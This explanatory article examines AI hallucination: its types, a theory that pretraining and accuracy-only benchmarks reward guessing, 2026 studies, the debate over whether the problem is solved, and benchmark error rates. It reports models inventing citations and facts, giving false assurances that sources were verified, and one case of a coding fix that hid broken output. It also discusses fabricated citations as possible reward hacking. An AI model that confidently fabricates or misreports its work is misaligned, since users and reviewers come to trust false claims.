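# Is AI Hallucination Solved for Users? Error Rates, Checking Habits and Harm

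## What hallucination is and why language models do it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund listed in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

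Models hallucinate less than they did in the first years of chatbots, and people now disagree about whether the remaining errors matter in practice. They disagree partly because the word "hallucination" refers to several different kinds of failure.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement of fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

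A fabricated reference is a citation to a work, court case or quotation that does not exist. When the same researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the models gave three titles of dissertations he never wrote. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) treats a real work cited with the wrong year or journal as a slip, but counts a real title attached to another real work's authors as fabricated, because the cited work does not exist.

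An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not contain the information attributed to it. Searching for the title will not reveal the error because the source exists. The reader has to open the source and look for the information.

The last kind is a misreading of text that the user supplied. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model can still answer Einstein, because much of its training text links him with relativity. Researchers often call an answer that contradicts the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and one that contradicts the outside world an extrinsic hallucination.

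### The dispute over the word

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the essayist Scott Alexander argues that the word "hallucination" makes models sound deranged when they are guessing, as students do in exams. At school, Alexander filled in C on multiple-choice questions he could not answer. But he was too embarrassed to write "John Smith" when asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, though the name is common enough that the guess had a tiny chance of being right and carried no penalty. He argues that models guess everywhere because embarrassment doesn't stop them. Alexander first meant to call the errors lies, citing research in which features related to deception became active inside a model as it hallucinated. Friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide.

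Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten preferred "confabulation", the neuropsychological term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. Another wanted to keep "hallucination" and suspected that any new name would be a way to shed a bad reputation. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that "hallucination" was itself the marketing success, because people may not be responsible for their hallucinations but somebody is always responsible for a shameless guess.

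*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in a narrower technical sense, for arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the question. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose limiting "hallucination" to confident errors, so that a wrong answer with an honest "I'm not sure" would not count. Their proposal has the largest practical consequence of all these, because a model could then hallucinate less without answering any more questions correctly.

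### Why pretraining produces errors

The fullest theory of why language models hallucinate comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They posted it in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first half of the theory covers pretraining, when a model learns to predict words from a huge body of text.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses photo sorting to illustrate why language models get some things right and others wrong. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled pictures, but no program will do well at predicting each pet's birthday, because the pictures contain no information about the date. Spelling is like the first task because it has regular patterns that a model can learn, while a stranger's birthday is like the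 second.

The mathematical argument makes this precise by linking writing to an easier task, judging whether statements written by someone else are valid.

1. Take a pile of plausible statements. Half come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be entirely true, and half are falsehoods picked at random. The job is to label each statement valid or invalid.
2. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Set a cut-off at 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and label as valid whatever the model rates above it.
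3. A falsehood above the cut-off is a labelling mistake. It is also something the model will sometimes write.
4. A truth below the cut-off does its damage less directly. Pretraining pushes the model to put about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. The few truths down there can absorb only a sliver of it, so the rest lands on falsehoods.

Because the pile is half truths and half falsehoods, each mistake carries only half its weight in the labelling job. That is where the factor of two in the result comes from:

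error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in labelling − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability above the cut-off departs from that of the training text. For birthdays, V/E, the ratio of valid to wrong statements, is small because every right date has 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would predict the training text better. When a birthday is missing from the training data, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so its error rate at labelling dates is near one half. Doubling that rate gives about one, and V/E and δ are both small, so nearly every such date the model writes will be wrong.

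A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on these facts must be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of items that occur once in a sample indicates how likely the next item is to be one the sample lacks. A model may well memorise a birthday it has seen once, but many such birthdays imply many others that are missing from the data, and on those the model can only guess. Country capitals appear in the data repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

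All this depends on the assumption that, outside its training text, the model has no reliable signal that separates facts from falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states this assumption for Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem, which the newer theorem builds on. The assumption is plainly right for a stranger's birthday, but less obviously so for facts that can be partly inferred from other facts.

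References have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though few published works should appear only once in the training data, since authors, libraries and other papers mention them many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

The theory does not make hallucination inevitable either. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a question-and-answer database with a calculator and having the system reply "I don't know" to any question neither can answer.

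### Why the errors survive further training

After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. Post-training could teach the model abstention, which means saying that it does not know instead of answering. According to the second half of the theory, tests are much of the reason that post-training teaches this only partly.

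Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. On a test that gives no such credit, guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while answering "I don't know" has no chance.

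A 2025 comparison by OpenAI shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model answered almost all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, despite making nearly three times as many errors.

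Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing earns 0.5 points on average, so it is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point, and abstaining is better. Under this penalty, a guess with probability p of being right breaks even when p − 3(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

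| Chance of being right | Average score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In general a penalty of L points puts the threshold at L/(1 + L). (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 next to the 75% threshold. That is a slip, and its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into each question, so that the model has the stakes in front of it, and they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they conflict. Under ordinary accuracy scoring the safeguard cut errors but lowered all four models' scores, so a developer chasing the leaderboard would drop it. With the rule stated in the question, it raised all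 four scores at every penalty. (Where the penalty was zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

This is good evidence that ordinary scoring penalizes a fix that works. The researchers trained no models, so it doesn't show whether a model trained under the new scoring would hallucinate less. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer was also not enough by itself. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models abstained too rarely, and without the safeguard each would have scored higher by never answering.

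### What other research in 2026 adds

The pretraining half of the theory concerns facts that a model never learned, but many errors have another cause. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the key name, and had it continue. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked plain questions in different wordings and in both directions, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played their first gig.

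GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but the frontier models could not recall 25–33% of them when they answered straight away. Writing out intermediate reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. Frontier models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones but recalled far fewer of them. These results do not refute the theorem, because they concern facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, and may not hold for a date that appears in a single obituary. They do mean that a wrong answer on an obscure subject is weak evidence that the training data lacked the right one.

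Yona and colleagues question how well abstention can remedy hallucination. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure withholds right answers along with wrong ones, unless its confidence separates the two. Calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right, does not guarantee this separation. A model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors.

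Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of questions wrong. Cutting that to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers when its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as in the weaker published results. When the separation matched the stronger results, the loss was still about 28%. They infer that most past gains came from models storing more facts, and that models improved little at recognising which facts they lack. If so, better benchmarks would remove one reason for models to guess, but another would remain because developers are often unwilling to give up so many useful answers.

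Post-training also appears to make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. The models were Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all small compared with the leading commercial models. After post-training, they gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which they had assigned an average word probability of at least 0.95. The chat format of the prompts caused part of the rise, but the number still increased severalfold without that format.

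That probability is internal to the model and doesn't measure how confident the wording sounds. It matters because automatic filters use it to flag doubtful answers. When the question was repeated, about two thirds of these near-certain errors came back unchanged, so asking again is not a reliable remedy. This makes them different from the shifting answers that some researchers call confabulation.

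It is less clear whether this supports Kalai's account. In the Tülu 3 family, whose developers release every intermediate version, near-certain errors rose at each training stage. This includes the last stage, which resembles exam scoring because it rewards answers that a program can verify as right. Huang and colleagues stress a different mechanism. A common training method widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers without limit, even where the model has no knowledge behind either. When they capped the gap in long training runs on Mistral-7B, near-certain errors fell by up to 35% compared with the uncapped method.

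Outsiders cannot repeat such comparisons on most commercial products because the developers do not release the version from before post-training. An older result for a large model, GPT-4, points the same way. Plots from OpenAI's 2023 report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

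Naboulsi looked for the same pattern in citations, using Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo-2 at 13 billion. On questions about little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation rose from about 5% before post-training to about 57% after it. Across all the questions, asking post-trained models for citations raised the share from 34% to 74%. The share was 28 points lower when the prompt instead asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

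One explanation is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. The evidence for this is incomplete. Models rarely cite anything before post-training, which keeps their early fabrication figure low. Naboulsi also preregistered a prediction that fabrication would rise most on questions whose real sources are hardest to recall, but it did not. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", since the models may just be following the request for citations.

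### What web search changes

A chatbot with web search does not have to rely on what the model has memorised. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds their text to the prompt. The model then writes a search-backed answer from that text, usually with links. This helps most with facts that appear once or never in the training data, where the theory predicts the most hallucination.

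The model still has to run the search, and Yona and colleagues argue that this depends on the same weak sense of its own uncertainty. A model without that sense searches when it doesn't need to and fails to search when it should. It also has no good basis for choosing between a page and what it has memorised when the two conflict. Even when the model does search, it may find nothing or the wrong thing. Naboulsi notes that legal research tools query a database of cases before they answer, but this does not guarantee that they retrieve the right case. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a search doesn't settle the question, exam-style scoring still rewards a guess.

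Some errors don't come from missing facts, so looking things up cannot fix them. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, answered correctly by spelling the word out first.

Misreading is the more serious limit, because a search-backed answer depends on how well the model reads the pages. Hu and colleagues tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists and a fact that ruled one of them out. Models often chose the wrong scientist even when they had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The researchers found similar lapses in everyday questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend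 walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Search was off in these tests, but a model reading a retrieved page must also follow the supplied text over a familiar association.

Links taken directly from search results normally lead to real pages, so fabricated references should become rarer. A model can still cite a page that doesn't support its claim, and a working link makes the citation look reliable.

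## The main views on whether the problem is solved

In June 2025 Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the hosting company Fly.io, called hallucination "(more or less) a solved problem". He meant that models still make things up, but in programming other software now catches these errors before they cause trouble. Much of the wider argument is about whether anything similar is true of law, medicine, journalism or ordinary questions.

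### Solved for practical purposes

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), Ptacek writes, "If hallucination matters to you, your programming language has let you down." The essay is about agents, which are programs that let a model write files, run tools and react to the results. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, the agent tries to compile the code, gets an error and passes it back to the model, which tries again. The programmer sees this only by reading the log.

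Ptacek's claim is narrower than the slogan suggests. The essay covers only software, and he is inclined to believe the skeptics about art, music and writing. He is sure that hallucination still matters in some environments. He relies on the compiler and tests to deal with invented functions, and deals with other errors himself. He tells programmers to read any code that other people will depend on, and says he edits almost everything his own model writes before it goes into a project.

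Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had made a more careful version of the argument three months earlier in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025). He uses "hallucination" only for outright inventions, such as a software library that doesn't exist. Running the code exposes these at once, which gives programmers "a powerful form of fact checking for free". Willison says the real risk is mistakes that the compiler doesn't catch, which happen all the time. Readers of prose have no such automatic check, so they need a critical eye and fact-checking skills.

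Some programmers went further and changed their software to match the model's hallucinations. Steve Yegge maintains Beads, a command-line tool that coding agents use. When agents tried commands that did not exist, he added them, until nearly every command they tried worked. Willison's *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"* quotes Yegge's January 2026 account and a similar July 2025 story about the music service Soundslice, which built a feature because ChatGPT kept describing it to people as if it existed. Yegge and Soundslice could do this because they control the software in question, but nobody can change a court case or the correct dose of a drug to match a model's output.

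Shoer (2026), in *The "Generative AI" Post*, accepts the argument for code and mathematical proofs. Both use structured languages in which only some expressions are valid, so a checker can remove many of a model's mistakes. Shoer objects that people who work on such problems too easily assume the same is true of all knowledge work.

TypeSafe AI made a bolder claim in September 2026, when it launched a model called Jev and advertised no hallucinations. Jev writes no text and can only classify, route, score or decide. According to Kahan (2026), in *בלי הזיות* ("Without Hallucinations"), it returns answers only from a set defined in advance and can signal uncertainty. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, argues that this makes "no hallucinations" close to true by definition, so the claim is not evidence that anyone has solved the general problem. A model that can only choose between labels can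 still choose the wrong one, and approving a fraudulent payment loses money even if the model has invented nothing.

### The replies to Ptacek

The essay drew 695 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News within two hours, as Willison noted in a post of the same title (2025). Ptacek later said there that he had wanted to disrupt a stale, uninformed argument more than to persuade anyone.

One group of critics denied that agents reliably recover from their own errors. Ptacek had already made his case on Hacker News (2025) in May, in a discussion of a programmer whose models kept confusing two Python libraries, polars and pandas. A user replied that agents "just go off on a hallucination loop" or wreck the existing code. The same user had seen Claude 3.5 keep using an old version of a library even when given the new documentation. A defender conceded that agents can "spin out" and said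 he simply rejects the changes and rewrites his prompt.

Recovery was also uneven in other reports from that period. Surge AI, a data company, gave three coding agents the same problem. One spiralled into hallucinations and failed, one spiralled but recovered, and one avoided hallucinations altogether. *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, the best-known rebuttal, by Ludic, is mostly about ethics, hype and the lack of evidence for large productivity gains, but it quotes a programmer whose agent spent five hours failing to fix errors in its tests. In a case like that, the programmer loses time, but the failing tests keep anyone from mistaking the broken code for working code. These reports also concern models from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how often current agents get stuck.

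Ptacek told readers that failures with the tools of six months earlier no longer counted. In response to this sort of discounting, Ludic points out that enthusiasts had sounded just as confident six months earlier.

Other critics accept that compilers catch invented functions but object that these were never the main danger. *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, by Krycho, is a reply to Willison, but its point applies equally to Ptacek. Krycho argues that a tool that gets the most basic and checkable things wrong will also get subtler things wrong, so it is sensible for a programmer to lose confidence after seeing an invented function. Glyph, in *I Think I'm Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, adds that models make mistakes "in the places that you are least likely to notice", where a person wouldn't make them. Glyph admits to a strong bias against the technology and little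 experience with it. But a Hacker News user who is comfortable with agents lists similar remaining problems, including security holes, code that is never called, and the right work done in the wrong place.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes one such mistake. A developer asked Claude for help with a crash in a program called Vendetect. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a fix with a plausible explanation. The fix stopped the crash, but the program no longer produced any output. The existing tests failed when the reviewer ran them. This partly supports Ptacek, since ordinary tests exposed the error. But the broken fix still reached a human reviewer, and a reviewer who checked only that the crash was gone would have accepted it.

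So Ptacek's argument depends on how much testing and reading people do. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu recalls heavy testing at a former employer, which had no code review by default but had about 1,000 machines constantly generating and running tests for roughly 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. Many projects have nothing like this. Mims (2026), in *Vibe-Coded AI 'Slop' Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code*, reports complaints about programmers who skip design and testing and just prompt a model for the finished software. GitHub, the main repository of open-source code, has introduced new policies to deal with the results.

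Reading the code is the other safeguard, and people disagree about how realistic it is. In the Hacker News thread on the essay, which frontpage reproduces, one commenter joked about having a second agent review the first agent's work. Ptacek asked why anyone would do this "and not just read the code yourself". Another user answered that reading code is more tedious than writing it, and that Ptacek himself recommends models for tedious work. Willison (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who thought a year later that some teams were making real leaps with AI, but that skeptics were right to worry about shipping code "faster than engineers can read it".

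### Not solved

Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, is not reassured by falling error counts. He compares the remaining errors to an iceberg, and says that hearing most of it is under water doesn't make anyone feel better. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, published in 2026, he calls language models "plausibility engines". Developers optimise them for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and finished tasks, and Klein argues that optimising for anything other than truth makes them less truthful.

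That criticism is about developers' aims, which could in principle change. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a stronger claim when she told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, 2023). In her view, a language model only ever makes things up, by choosing likely strings of words, and when the result happens to be correct, "that is by chance". She said tuning may make it right more often, but some ways of failing will remain.

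Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expressed a similar view in a remark that Willison (2023) reposted. He wrote that hallucination "is all LLMs do", calling them "dream machines", and that people complain only when the output is factually wrong. Unlike Bender, he added that the output is useful most of the time.

A commenter discussing the OpenAI post by Kalai and colleagues objected that calling every output a hallucination makes the word meaningless. Nobody could then say that one model hallucinates less than another, and some plainly do. This is a good objection. Bender and Karpathy are right that the same process produces true and false sentences, but that doesn't make the two equally likely. Models nearly always get country capitals right, for instance.

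The claim that hallucination "cannot be solved" may mean that no model will answer every possible question correctly. This is hard to dispute, because some facts appear in no training text and on no web page. The claim may also mean that no system can avoid hallucinating, which is false, as the earlier example of a database joined to a calculator shows. It is still an open question whether a system can stay nearly free of hallucinations and answer enough questions to be useful.

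The claim that hallucination "has not been solved" is more modest. It applies to the products people use now, so a fix next year would not make it wrong today. Researchers are still looking for a fix. In September 2026 the Acceleration Consortium at the University of Toronto announced that a group led by Oleksandr Voznyy had developed a training architecture with the potential to eliminate hallucinations, though so far this is more a hope than a result. The group is seeking a patent, and the announcement puts chemistry and medicine ahead of language models among the likely uses.

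The problem may also persist for a commercial reason. Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, says in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) that chatbots could show how confident the model is in an answer, but that their makers have no real incentive to do it. "Accuracy costs money," he says. "Being helpful drives adoption." Sanders still thinks people should use generative AI twice as much as they do.

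The essayist Freddie deBoer argues from his own experiments in *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump*. In August 2025, a week after GPT-5 came out, he asked it and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for quotations and citations on very specific questions. The answers included invented sources. When he pointed this out, the replies contained apologies and assurances that the next source was real and verified, but that source was often invented too. The false assurances bother deBoer more than the invented sources, because many of ChatGPT's users believe such assurances.

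deBoer was deliberately trying to cause hallucinations and had found a kind of request that did it easily. His examples therefore show that GPT-5 could fail badly, but not how often it failed in ordinary use. He doesn't think a benchmark can settle the matter either, only the accumulated experience of millions of prompts.

Some users still reported bad experiences in 2026. In May a Hacker News user reported seeing hallucinations "ALL the time" with Claude Opus 4.7, but said they were obvious only in subjects the user knew well. Another described a model that quoted a hardware specification word for word one day and made up a section number the next. Complaints like these don't show how often models hallucinate, and people with no trouble have little reason to post. They do suggest that users may judge a model's reliability by its answers on subjects they already know well, where they need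 it least.

### It need not be solved

Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, argued in April 2024 that hallucination could be solved but did not have to be. Fortune's headline called him an "ex-Google AI researcher", though the article says he had been a research intern there. Habib argued that people already use imperfect software. A search engine lets users choose from a ranked list of links, and the AI search service Perplexity gives citations they can open. In his view, designers know how to build such "fault-tolerant" products, so a model can be useful even if it still makes mistakes.

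Habib also thought some invention was desirable if something filtered it afterwards, because a model has to propose odd and novel ideas to help create new knowledge. Shane Orlick, president of the marketing software company Jasper, had gone further in O'Brien's story and called hallucinations "an added bonus", because customers liked the unexpected angles.

How far this goes depends on how much error the task can absorb before the result does damage. A marketing team loses a few seconds on a bad slogan. The computer scientist Ganesh Bagler, who has worked for years on getting AI to invent recipes, pointed out in the same story that one hallucinated ingredient can ruin a dish. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), which reposts a New York Times article, similarly states that hallucinations may not trouble many people but are serious for anyone handling court documents, medical information or sensitive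 business data.

For tasks like these, practitioners who defend the tools usually say that people should check anything important, as they should have done anyway. Sanders' rule is "trust, but verify". One participant in the 2025 Hacker News discussion had noticed that non-programmers often worry less than programmers about inaccuracy, because they expect to check the output, treat it as a starting point, or reason that people make mistakes too. The New York Times applied the same standard to its own staff in May 2026, after a reporter printed an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation. The editors wrote in a note, reproduced in Willison's collection, that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

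deBoer's answer is that this advice gives away most of what made the tools attractive. The point of automation is to save human effort, and a person who has to verify everything has saved much less of it. One of his readers, a software engineer, claimed that in most professional fields verifying a model's work takes longer than doing the work. Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu helps businesses manage hallucination, told the Times that failing to deal with the errors properly "basically eliminates the value of A.I. systems". (Verma sells a remedy, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious.)

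Willison has little patience with the programmers' version of this complaint, that it would be faster to write the code than to review it. He thinks programmers who say this have neglected the skill of reading other people's code. That may be fair to programmers, who can also run the code they have read, but it is less persuasive about a research report. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool more widely in February 2025, Willison himself noted that checking the references catches most hallucinations but cannot show what the tool left out.

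Someone also has to build fault tolerance, and customers suffer when a company neglects it. On the same day in 2024, Habib discussed Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after buying a full-price ticket. Habib called the incident "completely avoidable" and blamed poor testing and missing guardrails. The case shows how a company can give a customer an unreliable answer without any safeguard to catch the mistake, but it isn't evidence about language models, because the airline told Fortune that the chatbot predated generative AI.

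### Why improvement might bring its own danger

Another worry applies even if models keep improving. Axios wrote in 2026 that people might stop checking AI altogether if it is right often enough. Users learn to be careful with a chatbot that is wrong a third of the time, but if only one answer in a hundred is wrong, they come to see checking as a waste of time and put the wrong answer into their report unchecked.

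Bender predicted in 2023 that the errors left after further tuning would probably be harder to notice because they would be more obscure. If she is right, users are checking less while the remaining errors take more skill to spot. Willison sees something similar in code, where good variable names and convincing comments can give a reviewer a false sense of security.

Organisations may also stop consulting the person who would have noticed an AI's error. Willison's collection includes a comic monologue by Ada James, posted on TikTok in November 2025, about Brenda, a finance employee who looks after her company's spreadsheets. Her boss asks an AI to change a formula instead of sending the report back to her. The AI gets it wrong, and he can't tell because he never understood the spreadsheet. A lower error rate would give him even less reason to ask Brenda.

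A more accurate model can let more errors through than the one it replaces if users' checking drops far enough. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and its user catches 6, leaving 4. If a better model gives 5 wrong answers and the user has stopped checking, all 5 get through. If it gives only 2, the user is better off than before, even without checking. Settling the argument therefore requires figures for how much errors and checking have each fallen, and for how much harm the uncaught errors do.

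### Two forecasts

Two people who expected the problem to fade gave dates that have now passed. The first was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At a university in Delhi in June 2023, Bagler asked him about hallucinated recipes. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these". He also said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. His deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025.

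Habib made the second forecast in April 2024, when he said a solution would come "within a year", or by April 2025. He argued that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy surprisingly well before developers train it on human preferences, and that this training undoes the match. In his view, the knowledge is "kind of there already", so developers only have to preserve it.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the month of Habib's deadline. On PersonQA, the company's test designed to elicit hallucinations, o3 had a hallucination rate of 0.33, about twice the 0.16 of the older o1, and the smaller o4-mini had a rate of 0.48. (OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all the questions or only of those the model attempted.) o3 was also right more often than o1, with an accuracy of 0.59 against 0.47, because it made more claims overall. Willison, who quoted the figures,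 doubted that one internal test deserved the headlines it got. Still, it is hard to call the problem solved when a leading developer's new model hallucinated more than its older one on the developer's own test.

Habib was right that later training damages calibration, as the evidence on GPT-4 suggests. But he was too hopeful about how much preserving calibration would help, because good calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong.

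Altman predicted that models would be in "a much, much better place" and that people would stop talking about hallucinations. The first prediction has to be judged by error rates, but the second was wrong. In late May and early June 2025, Axios was reporting on a US government health report that cited nonexistent studies and on a newspaper reading list full of invented books. Ptacek published his essay on 2 June, almost exactly two years after Altman's visit, and even he complained that hallucination was the first thing developers brought up when anyone suggested using a language model.

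### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

- How often do models err? deBoer distrusts benchmarks, and Klein suspects that the errors people see are a small part of the total. If wrong answers have become rare on the questions people really ask, both have a much weaker case.
- Are references a special case? deBoer got his inventions by asking for quotations and citations. If models are unusually bad at these, his results say less about other requests.
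- Do people check? Ptacek relies on tests and on programmers who read code, while Habib relies on users who open the links. Neither defence works if nobody does it.
- Do people notice errors unaided? If Bender and Glyph are right about where the mistakes fall, careful reading will miss many of them, and only outside evidence will help.
- Do fewer errors mean less harm? They do unless people relax faster than models improve, or unless the errors that remain are the expensive ones.
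- Does checking work at a bearable cost? A compiler checks for invented functions almost for free. deBoer and Verma think that with most other work, the checking can use up much of what the model saved.

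## How often current models give false answers

Published error rates run from a few per cent to more than half, largely because the tests use different questions. In autumn 2026, on hard expert questions without web search, one of the best models gave wrong answers to about 5 per cent of questions and another to about 22 per cent. With search on, the best chatbots of early 2026 gave wrong answers to about 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, but most did far worse when the question contained a mistake. None of these figures is a good estimate of the error rate on everyday questions, such as those about a broken boiler or a tax form.

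### Hard questions without search

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without looking anything up, and whether it abstains when it can't. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work at a benchmarking firm, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question in the test is which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and another is what type of error JavaScript throws when a programmer uses "delete" on "super.prop".

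The model gets no tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A second model sorts the answers into four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

Call the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers c, p, i and a. The test reports three figures, and a fourth follows from them:

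- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- wrong-answer share = i / (c + p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers, so it runs from −100 to 100. Unlike the other measures, the hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions to which the model gave a false answer.

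In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a harder version, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Some questions are public and others are private. A model that had memorised the public questions would score higher on them, but across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points higher on the private ones.

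### Why the hallucination rate misleads

Around 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version (68%) and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54) and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures are enough to work out how often each model was wrong.

For Fable the sum is short. The net score is the accuracy minus the wrong-answer share, so the wrong-answer share is 68 − 46 = 22 in 100. Fable failed to give the right answer to 32 questions in 100, and 22/32 is a hallucination rate of about 69%. (The published figures are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.)

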